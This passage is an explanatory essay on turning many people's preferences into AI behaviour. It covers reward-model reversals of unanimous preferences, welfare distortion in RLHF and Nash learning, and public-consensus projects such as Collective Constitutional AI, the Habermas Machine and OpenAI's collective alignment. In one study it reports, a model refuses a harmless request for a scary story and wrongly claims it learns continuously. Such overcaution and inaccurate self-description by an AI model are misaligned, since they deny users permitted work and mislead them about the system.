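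The raters in this construction disagree about every pair but one. The disputed comparisons determine the whole polynomial, so it can't be adjusted to rank the agreed pair correctly. Hollender and Kraiczy prove a similar result for small neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, provided the weights are limited in size. They conjecture that it extends to deeper networks and to the transformers behind modern language models.

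Every fixed model of these kinds violates unanimity on some set of answers. For any given set, though, a flexible enough model could avoid this by giving each answer its own score. So making a model larger may well reduce the number of reversals on a particular dataset, even though no fixed size prevents them on every dataset.

Better data can also help. In the one-rater example, two of the three comparisons involved large differences in detail, so they dominated the fit. Hollender and Kraiczy consider an ideal dataset in which the differences between answers are all the same size and point equally often in every direction. They prove that if at least two raters have different preferences, a linear reward model fitted to such data respects every unanimous preference, including those about pairs that no rater has compared.

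With data like this, each rater's share of the loss depends only on the length of the model's arrow and the angle between it and the rater's arrow. If the model reversed a preference that all the raters shared, the developer could lower the loss by turning the model's arrow closer to all of theirs at once. The best fit therefore can't reverse such a preference.

Both conditions on the data matter. Hollender and Kraiczy show that unanimity can still fail if the directions are evenly spread but the lengths vary. A developer can easily equalise the lengths by dividing each difference by its length before calculating the loss. Covering all directions evenly is harder and may require reweighting the comparisons or collecting new ones.

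Even with ideal data, a linear model may disagree with the majority on some pairs when different weights would have matched the majority on all of them. Hollender and Kraiczy question whether that is a fault. If 51% of raters have one set of weights and 49% have another, a model that follows every majority copies the larger group completely, and switches to the other group if a few people change sides. A developer might prefer a compromise between the two groups.

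Ge and colleagues fix the problem by changing the rule instead of the data. They prove that majority labels alone don't fix it, because any linear rule that uses only the winner of each majority vote will sometimes reverse a unanimous preference. Such a rule treats a 100 to 0 vote the same as a 51 to 49 vote, so when the features force it to reverse a majority, it may reverse the unanimous one.

Ge and colleagues' own rule fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it considers the answers that some set of weights could put there without reversing any unanimous preference, and picks the one that beats the most other answers by majority. Since they assume that every rater's ranking comes from a set of weights, at least one ranking always meets this condition. They describe their results as theoretical and do not claim that their rule would train a better AI system.

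### How often does it happen?

Each of these proofs constructs a case in which a reward model fails, but none shows that such cases are common. Measuring how common they are requires fitting reward models to real preferences and counting the reversals, which *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) does for linear models.

They mainly study what it takes to make a linear reward model respect unanimous and majority preferences. They drop Ge and colleagues' assumption that each rater's ranking comes from a set of weights. Suppose, for example, that three answers have a single feature, with values 0, 1 and 2, and everyone likes the middle one best. No weight can put it first, because a positive weight favours the third answer and a negative weight favours the first. But if the weight is 1, adding 1.001 to the middle answer's score puts it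 ahead of the third by 2.001 to 2. They also point out an incorrect value in Ge and colleagues' proof, which can be fixed without changing the theorem.

Nasipuri and colleagues allow every answer an adjustment like this. They first drop enough majority preferences to break any Condorcet cycles, then look for the smallest total adjustment that makes the scores match the remaining preferences. This total measures how badly the features fit what people want. It has an upper limit because a developer could always ignore the features and space the scores evenly. With four answers and a required lead of 1, the scores could be 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, for a total adjustment of 4. More generally, with *m* answers and a required lead of η, the total never needs to exceed about η*m*²/4, and in some cases it must be at least half of that.

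Each adjustment applies to only one answer, however, so it can't help score a new one. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore propose a second method, which chooses weights that produce few reversals even without the adjustments. They compared it with an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit on data from a Google DeepMind project in which each person in a group of five ranked four AI-written statements about a public question. They used an existing language model to get 768 features for each statement, and in some tests compressed these into fewer. The table gives the share of unanimous preferences that each method reversed in some of the tests.

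| Questions | Features | Bradley-Terry | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 768 | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| 500 | 500 | 3.3% | 5.1% |
| 500 | 150 | 8.3% | 9.3% |
| 100 | 100 | 5.7% | 5.9% |
| 100 | 25 | 14.9% | 13.7% |

With all 768 features, the Bradley-Terry model reversed about 2.2% of unanimous preferences. It reversed 22.7% of the preferences that only a majority shared, while the new method reversed 1.7%. Both methods made more mistakes with fewer features, as we would expect if reversals happen because the model can't represent what people want. In five of the eight tests with compressed features, the Bradley-Terry model reversed fewer unanimous preferences than the new method.

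These figures are only a rough guide to practice. Full reward models usually adjust their features as well as the final weights during training, which might reduce reversals. Nasipuri and colleagues also limited the size of each weight, which can itself cause reversals, as the one-rater example shows. They counted mistakes on the same comparisons they used for fitting, so both methods might do worse on new ones. Five people also agree much more easily than 100 do. The reported percentages imply that about a quarter of the pairs in the largest test were unanimous.

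A developer could test a full reward model more directly by setting aside some of the pairs on which every rater agreed, training the model on the rest, and counting how many of the set-aside preferences it reverses. She should then look at the reversed pairs, since misranking two equally safe paraphrases is a much smaller problem than ranking twelve tablets above two.

### What a win rate leaves out

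A reward model could respect every unanimous preference and still serve people badly when they disagree. Suppose 100 raters compare two versions of the painkiller answer. The longer version warns people who take blood thinners not to use the drug, and the shorter version omits this warning. Ninety raters don't take blood thinners and slightly prefer the shorter version, which gives each of them 1 more unit of welfare than the longer one. The other ten take blood thinners, and the shorter version gives each of them 30 fewer units.

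Replacing the longer version with the shorter one would give the 90 raters who prefer it a total gain of 90 units and the other ten a total loss of 300. The shorter version still scores 2.2 higher because the vote is 90 to 10. The gap would be the same if each of the ten lost only 1 unit, for a net gain of 80. A method that uses only the win rate cannot distinguish the two cases.

How consistently raters pick one answer over another reveals something about how much they care. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a rater who values one answer 1 unit more than the other picks it 73% of the time, and a rater who values it 5 units more picks it more than 99% of the time. Stronger preferences than that barely change the choices, since going from 5 units to 30 raises the probability by less than one percentage point.

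Asking each rater more than once can recover some of the information that a single vote loses. A 50-50 vote could mean that everyone is indifferent, or that half the raters strongly prefer each answer. If each person compares the same two answers again, indifferent raters will repeat their first choice only half the time, while those with strong preferences nearly always will. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons per rater are enough to work out how preferences vary across the population. The time people take to choose may also indicate how much they care.

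With this information, a developer could decide how to weigh total welfare against fairness. Suppose one answer is worth 2 units to everyone, and another is worth 3 to half the raters and 1 to the rest. The average is 2 in both cases, but a developer who cares about equality would choose the first. A single comparison from each rater isn't enough to apply her standard.

### How much welfare can a method lose?

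Computer scientists measure the welfare a method can lose because of missing information by the method's distortion. This is the best average welfare any method could achieve divided by the average welfare this method achieves, in the worst case that fits the given win rates. A method with a distortion of 1 loses nothing, while one with a distortion of 10 may deliver only a tenth of the possible welfare.

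Halpern and colleagues report bounds on distortion that Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang proved in 2025. In their model, each answer is worth between 0 and 1 to each rater, and raters choose between answers according to a Bradley-Terry formula that multiplies the difference in value by a number η. The larger η is, the more reliably raters notice small differences. When η is 20, a rater picks the better of two answers 73% of the time if their values differ by 0.05.

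An example shows why the distortion can be large. Suppose η is 20, and 69% of raters value answer A at 0.05 and answer B at 0. The other 31% value B at 1 and A at 0. The first group picks A 73% of the time and the second group almost never does, so A wins 50.4% of the votes. But the average welfare with A is about 0.035, roughly a ninth of the 0.31 with B.

When η is large, the worst cases are roughly as follows:

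| Method | Worst-case distortion |
|---|---|
| RLHF with a Bradley-Terry reward model | At least η, and at most proportional to η² |
| Nash learning from human feedback | At most η/2 |
| Any method with one comparison from each rater | At least η/2 |

The first row applies when the developer can give each answer its own score and doesn't penalise the system for changing its behaviour. With η at 20, RLHF may then deliver a twentieth of the best possible welfare or less, while Nash learning delivers at least about a tenth. One reason RLHF can do worse is that an answer may have the highest average win rate even though most people prefer another answer to it, as happened with B in the first example.

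Choosing at random doesn't solve the problem. A coin toss between two answers always gives at least half of the best possible welfare, but a random choice among 100 answers may give only a hundredth of it.

The model also assumes that an answer is worth at most 1 to any rater, whether it saves her a minute or prevents internal bleeding. If some people actually have much more at stake than everyone else, the loss could exceed these bounds.

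### Nash learning and maximal lotteries

Nash learning from human feedback uses a model that predicts which of any two answers people would prefer, instead of giving each answer a single score. The goal is a system whose answers win at least half of their comparisons against those of any rival system. In practice, the system trains against versions of itself.

For a single question with a fixed list of answers, the ideal result is a maximal lottery, which assigns probabilities to the answers so that no other choice would beat it on average. If one answer beats each of the others in a majority vote, it gets all the probability. In the first example that answer is A, but RLHF favours B.

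If the majorities form a Condorcet cycle, the lottery splits the probability among several answers. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 70% prefer C to A. The maximal lottery picks B 50% of the time, and A and C 25% each. Against this lottery, someone who always answered A would win 60% of the time when it picks B, win 30% when it picks C, and tie when it picks A, for an average of 50%. Always answering B or C would also average 50%.

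A maximal lottery also respects unanimity. If everyone prefers A to B, A wins at least as many comparisons as B against every other answer. Any lottery that gave B some probability would lose to one that gave that probability to A instead, so a maximal lottery never picks B. This guarantee covers the ideal lottery, but a real system has to learn raters' preferences and its own behaviour from limited data, using weights shared across many questions.

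Adding exact copies of an answer doesn't change the probability a maximal lottery gives to the other answers, but adding near-copies can, because even a tiny majority for one version over another counts as a win. Halpern and colleagues point out that this can happen however similar the copies are.

Nash learning does not protect a minority with a lot at stake. In the painkiller example, 90 of the 100 raters prefer the version without the warning, so a maximal lottery would choose it every time, as it would if the vote were 51 to 49. Giving different answers to different users would help, but only if the system knew who takes blood thinners.

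## What have attempts to find public consensus on AI behaviour found?

A reward model learns from people's choices between particular answers. Several projects have instead asked members of the public what rules an AI system should follow, or compared their preferences with rules a developer has written. These projects have found wide agreement on general rules, such as telling the truth, but much less on what those rules require.

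The best-known early project began in 2023, when the AI company Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that studies public participation in decisions about technology. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team collected rules from the public and trained a language model on them.

The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults to match the national population by age, gender, income and region. Participants used a version of Polis, an online tool where people vote on short statements from other participants. They could agree, disagree or pass, and after 30 votes they could add statements. They cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements. The average participant cast fewer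 than 40 votes and so judged only a small part of that list.

### Counting agreement across groups

Under simple majority voting, one large camp could choose every rule. Polis looks for statements that people in different camps support. It places people who vote alike close together on a map, then divides the map into clusters called opinion groups. Anthropic's participants formed two, one nearly twice the size of the other. Each statement then gets a score for "group-aware consensus":

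group-aware consensus = P(agree | group 1) × P(agree | group 2) × …

Each factor is the estimated probability that a random member of one group agrees with the statement. The score is 1 if everyone in every group agrees, and 0 if nobody in at least one group does.

Suppose 600 people belong to one group and 400 to another, and they vote on two statements:

| Statement | Agreement in the larger group | Agreement in the smaller group | Agreement overall | Group-aware consensus |
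|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI should put liberty before welfare | 95% | 40% | 73% | 0.38 |
| The AI should ask if a request is unclear | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |

The statement about liberty has more supporters, but the statement about unclear requests has the higher score because neither group opposes it. Group size does not affect the score, so 40% agreement in the smaller group would lower it just as much if that group had only 50 members.

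Huang and colleagues kept statements that scored at least 0.723. If two groups support a statement equally, about 85% of each must agree for it to reach that score, so neither statement in the table would have passed. The median score was 0.70, so a typical statement came close.

The researchers based that cut-off on the length of Anthropic's existing list of principles, not on a theory of how much agreement amounts to consensus. The list contained 95 distinct ideas, so they took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95 ideas, to make the training comparable. If the list had contained 50 ideas, public statements would have needed a higher score to be included.

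The score also depends on how many groups the software finds. With three groups, 85% agreement in each gives only 0.61, so the same statement would fail. The formula protects a minority only if its members cluster in the same group. If there are two groups and 10% of each object to a statement, it still scores 0.81 and passes. People who take blood thinners, for example, are probably spread across political camps, so a rule that endangered them could count as a consensus between the groups. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process involves a kind of majority rule. The formula requires far more than a simple majority, but the objection is fair for minorities spread across the groups.

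### From agreed rules to a model's answers

The researchers turned the chosen statements into a "constitution" of 75 principles, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful." They used it for Constitutional AI, a training method in which a language model does some of the work of human raters by comparing answers according to written principles. They trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same.

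About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public constitution put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for disabled people. The overlap arose partly because the researchers gave participants 21 examples of useful statements, seven of which they had based on Anthropic's constitution. At least five of those seven reappear in the public constitution, including the rule against endorsing torture, slavery or cruelty. Participants did support these rules, but the overlap is weaker evidence that the public would have thought of them independently.

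The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and human raters found little difference between them in helpfulness or harmlessness. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. However, its answers to political survey questions were slightly less similar than the other model's to those of every American political group the researchers compared. Huang and colleagues think this was because the public model more often declined to give an opinion. A model that follows the public's rules need not give the same answers as the public, because people who are not impartial themselves can still agree that a chatbot should be.

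Some of the agreed rules had odd effects. One rule was "Choose the response that is least scary", and the public model refused when the researchers asked it for a very scary story about death. The model trained on Anthropic's constitution wrote one. Participants who supported the rule may have been thinking of threatening chatbots rather than ghost stories. Another rule favoured answers that indicate "learning from mistakes and improvement". When asked whether it could learn new things, the public model said it was designed to learn continuously, although its training had ended. The other model correctly said that it could not learn from conversations. Several of the public's rules also called for truthfulness, but participants had voted on each rule separately and never said which should prevail in a conflict.

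Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such conflicts to the model and had no direct measure of whether it followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) likewise noted that researchers had yet to investigate how far such models follow particular principles. Lower bias in the public model makes it more plausible that the rules made some difference, but nobody could say which rule was responsible. When Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in 2024, it said it had added a principle about disability rights from this research to their constitution.

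### Drafting a statement that a group can accept

Polis leaves participants to write the statements themselves. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a system that writes them instead, in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about the conditions for fair public discussion. It works with small groups on questions of public policy:

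1. Each member writes a private opinion.
2. A language model drafts many possible statements for the group.
3. A reward model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a simulated election uses the predictions to pick the most widely acceptable ones.
4. The members rank these and criticise the winner, and the system uses their criticisms to write a revised statement.

Across all the experiments, which involved 5,734 people, participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators, doing so 56% of the time in the direct comparison. The mediators were other participants with a financial incentive to write well, so the result does not show that the system would outperform a professional. Members' opinions on the questions also moved closer together, by about eight percentage points on the researchers' measure of agreement. The researchers found similar effects in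 an online citizens' assembly with a representative sample of British people.

Preferring the statements and changing opinions are different kinds of agreement. Suppose a group is divided over lowering the voting age, and the system writes, "We want young people to have a say, but we disagree about whether 16 is too young." All five members could accept this as a fair description and still plan to vote differently. The shift in opinions goes further, because some participants changed their answers to the original question. Good arguments may have persuaded them, or a fluent summary may have made one position sound more popular. AI systems can be very persuasive even when they are inaccurate.

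Tessler and colleagues pointed out that their system did not check facts. If all five members of a group believe something false, they may prefer a statement that repeats it. Because the system selects statements for acceptability, agreement is evidence that people find a statement acceptable, but much weaker evidence that it is right.

The experiments concerned British political questions, not the behaviour of AI systems. A developer could use the same method to draft rules for a chatbot, but as with Polis, some of the agreement would come from searching for wording that people will agree with.

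### Comparing the public with a developer's rules

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) examined whether the public agreed with the Model Spec, the company's long, existing set of rules for its models. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people who could read English, living in 19 countries, with roughly a third in the United States. Participants saw between five and twenty requests on which people might reasonably differ about the best response, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their choices. They did not read the rules themselves.

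OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same answers by applying the Model Spec. On average, people agreed with this model about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, expressing uncertainty, fairness and objectivity. It was lowest on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure measures how often people agreed with the model, not with one another. If it refers to choices between two answers, two people who each match the model 80% of the time, and whose disagreements with it are unrelated, would match each other only 68% of the time. The figure is also imperfect evidence that the public agrees with the rules, because the Model Spec leaves much open to interpretation and OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on human preference data. Some of the agreement may come from what the model learned about people's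 tastes in that training.

OpenAI used the disagreements to propose changes to the Model Spec. In one process, an AI model looked for patterns in the disagreements, suggested new wording, and tested whether it brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In another, a researcher read people's responses and wrote proposals, and an AI model checked whether the participants' explanations supported them. OpenAI's staff then adopted some proposals, postponed others, and rejected others for reasons of principle or practicality.

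OpenAI had some reason not to adopt everything that participants wanted. A person who ranks four answers to one political request does not have to consider what would happen if an AI system produced persuasive messages for millions of voters. But participants were therefore only advising OpenAI, which kept the final decision. The company did not show participants the final proposals to check that it had understood their views correctly. It acknowledges that heavy use of automation could weaken the legitimacy it hoped to gain.

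*CoVal*, a follow-up by Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), looked at the reasons behind the same participants' preferences. Participants had rated possible criteria for a good answer from −10 (strongly avoid) to 10 (strongly want) and could write their own. After cleaning, the dataset covered 986 requests and about 15,000 criteria.

Hitzig and colleagues published a full version, which keeps all the usable criteria, including those that conflict, and a "core" version, which keeps at most four highly rated criteria that are compatible with one another. For a request about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full version includes a demand to leave out religious commentary and another to explain the Islamic context. The core version omits both and keeps criteria for a neutral tone, cited facts, some mention of gender equality, and simple analogies. Someone who saw only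 the core version would think the participants shared a coherent standard, because the researchers built that version to be coherent. They acknowledge that it tends to reflect the dominant views in their sample.

The full version also involves choices. To score an answer, Hitzig and colleagues weight each criterion by multiplying its average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that 16 people rate at 8 on average gets a weight of 16, and one that a single person writes and rates at 10 gets a weight of 10. Nobody else could reject that person's criterion, because participants never saw what others had written.

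The researchers then tested the scores with 982 people, 297 of whom were new to the project. When two answers had different scores, individuals preferred the higher-scoring one just over 60% of the time. The scores matched the group's average ranking about 75% of the time. The second figure is higher because averaging removes individual disagreement. If 60% of people preferred the same answer in each comparison, a score that always ranked that answer higher would match the group perfectly but mispredict 40% of individual choices.

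In March 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* still listed collective alignment among the public feedback methods the company was investing in.

### What people ask for in their own words

Voting on statements and ranking answers both limit people, at least at first, to options provided by others. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) studied what people write without preset options. They used PRISM, a dataset with responses from 1,500 English-speaking online workers in 75 countries. Each person had written two to five sentences about how an AI system should always behave.

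One researcher read all the responses and recorded which values each person mentioned, and whether the person wanted them, opposed them or had mixed feelings. Truthfulness was the most popular, requested by 49%. The only other values requested by at least 20% were friendliness and care (23%), usefulness (22%), politeness (22%), and protecting people from danger (21%).

A few values attracted both support and opposition:

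| Value | In favour | Mixed | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 729 | 0 | 0 |
| Seeming human | 131 | 22 | 76 |
| Restrictions on harmful or offensive content | 106 | 18 | 38 |
| Trying to influence users, or being biased | 12 | 5 | 265 |

People disagreed about whether an AI system should feel like a real person, which some wanted and others found creepy, and about whether restrictions were protection or censorship. They agreed much more that AI systems should not push users towards an opinion. But those who complained of bias disagreed about its direction, with some objecting to a white, male, European outlook and others to a "woke" one.

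Even people who asked for truth meant different things by it. Some wanted the consensus of experts, some wanted every side of an argument, and some wanted facts that were unpopular or politically incorrect. These standards can conflict. When asking whether a vaccine is safe, one person may want a summary of the medical evidence, while another may want the AI system to give the vaccine's critics equal space. In one PRISM conversation about COVID vaccines, a user dismissed factually correct answers as propaganda.

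Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale conclude that the search for a single aligned model rests on "an illusion of consensus". Their evidence is strong for the contested values, but it shows less disagreement about truth than that phrase suggests. Most of the people who asked for truth used words such as "factual" or "accurate", and the researchers do not say how many held each of the more specific views. Nobody opposed truthfulness. The 51% who left it out may have taken it for granted, or may have been thinking about something else during a survey that typically took 13 minutes.

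The percentages also depend on who did the coding. A second researcher independently coded a tenth of the responses, and the two researchers' agreement was 0.49, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They differed especially in how they interpreted "friendliness and care", so its figure of 23% could easily have been higher or lower. A language model coding the same responses found most of the same top ten values but recorded more mentions overall.

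Findings also depend on who is sampled. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale estimate that people with a postgraduate degree were about 11 percentage points more likely to ask for truthfulness, and Latin Americans about 13 points less likely. Men were about 12 points less likely than other respondents to ask for friendliness and care. These estimates are exploratory, and open questions may exaggerate such differences because they record what comes to mind first. Still, a developer who recruited mainly male graduates might conclude that the public cares about accuracy and has little interest in warmth. PRISM covers many countries but has few participants from poorer ones.

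### How a survey can create a consensus

Anthropic's participants seem to agree about most things and PRISM's about very little, but the form of the question explains much of the contrast. Suppose 98% of people would agree with "The AI should tell the truth," and half of them would mention truth if asked an open question. A survey that asked people whether they agreed with the statement would find 98% support, while one that asked the open question would find 49% mentioning truth. The first survey measures how many people accept the rule, and the second measures how many think of it unprompted.

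Vague statements are easier to agree on because people can interpret them in whatever way suits them. The public constitution tells the model to choose the response with "the most good qualities", and another of its principles favours the "most acceptable" response. Few people would object to either principle, but neither would do much to settle an argument.

In Anthropic's results, the principle of treating everyone equally passed, but more specific statements that the AI system should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities and that it should correct historical injustices did not. A statement that it should protect free speech even when the content might be harmful also failed. People who share a commitment to equality can disagree about whether it requires giving some groups extra help, and an AI system that answers questions about hiring or university admissions may have to take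 a position on this.

People who ask for accurate answers also sometimes choose inaccurate ones. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale examined 50 PRISM conversations and found errors in 9 of the 12 responses that made factual claims. In two cases, the user chose the answer with the most mistakes. The sample is tiny, and those users probably wanted accurate answers but could not recognise them. Even so, a model trained on their choices would have learned something different from what they asked for.

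Leaving out contested statements can also make a group look more united than it is. Anthropic's participants disagreed about two statements, one that an AI system should put the common good before individual rights and another that it should put individual liberty before collective welfare. Neither passed the test for consensus, so the constitution omits both. That is reasonable if the aim is to list what people agree on, but the model still has to answer questions in which liberty and welfare conflict. Its answers will then depend on its earlier training or on how it interprets the remaining rules.

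People can also seem to agree because the options are too similar. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in representative samples from five countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the answers AI models typically give. If four candidate answers about a family quarrel all recommend talking it over, someone who thinks children should obey their parents has no way to say so. Her choice will be recorded as a preference for one version of advice she rejects. OpenAI tried to avoid this by generating answers from different points of view.

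Anthropic admitted only people who had both read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because people without that background had submitted many unusable statements in a trial. But people who know little about AI will also have to live with it, and they may be more worried by it or more easily misled. OpenAI required all its participants to read English. The surveys therefore cannot show whether the people they excluded would have agreed with the participants.

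The choice of topic also excludes some disagreements. Bachmann and colleagues say the first decision the public could help make is whether a developer should build an AI system for a particular purpose at all. Anthropic and OpenAI asked how a chatbot should behave, which assumes there will be one. A person who thinks nobody should use chatbots for emotional support can help make them gentler, but the results will not show her main objection.

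### A shared floor

Limited agreement still has value. If 85% or more of people in two opposed groups want a chatbot not to threaten its users, a developer has a good reason to adopt that rule, even if the same people disagree about free speech. The rule can serve as a minimum standard while people continue to argue about everything else.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel argues that the task of AI alignment is to find principles that "are widely held to be fair" (quoted by Huang and colleagues), rather than to discover the true moral theory and program it into machines. One place he looks for such principles is in what Rawls called an overlapping consensus, where people with different religions or philosophies support the same political principles, each for reasons that come from their own beliefs.

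A Christian may oppose torture because every person is made in God's image, a utilitarian because it causes terrible suffering, and a follower of Kant because it treats a person merely as a tool. They might never agree about God or the foundations of ethics, but they can agree on a rule against helping torturers. Gabriel suggests that human rights could provide principles that people across cultures accept for different reasons.

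Like the citizens who wanted the bridge, these three people agree for different reasons, but their agreement is more secure because it does not depend on conflicting predictions. Learning why the others support the rule gives none of them a reason to stop supporting it.

Rawls also distinguished an overlapping consensus from a truce. In a truce, two rival religions tolerate each other only because neither is strong enough to win, and either would abandon toleration if it gained enough power. In an overlapping consensus, each would still support toleration if it gained power, because its own beliefs favour toleration. A single survey cannot distinguish these cases. For example, a participant may agree that a chatbot should be politically neutral only because she expects her opponents to control it otherwise.

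Opponents of this approach can reply that it gives too much power to whoever decides which views count. Rawls wanted a consensus among *reasonable* doctrines, roughly those whose followers are willing to live with others on fair terms. A limit like this prevents a single group that favours torture from vetoing the rule against it, but somebody has to decide who is reasonable. Anthropic's researchers made a much more modest decision of this kind when they removed hateful statements before the vote.

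A floor can also be legitimate without being the best possible rule. Huang and colleagues think broad agreement is crucial to the legitimacy of public input, because groups that feel ignored may reject the result. That is plausible, but their floor has the support of a sample of Americans. Most Americans, and people in other countries who use the same system, have neither voted on it nor chosen anyone to vote for them.

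Where people disagree, a developer can sometimes let them choose for themselves. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale recommend that developers consider adapting AI systems to different values, and OpenAI is investing in personalisation but admits that its default settings remain powerful. Whether a chatbot seems human is a good choice to leave to users, though there may still be reasons to set limits, for instance if a friendly companion makes lonely people more isolated.

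Restrictions on dangerous content are much harder to personalise, because they also affect people other than the user. The developer has to choose one rule for everyone, even though the public has not agreed on what it should be.
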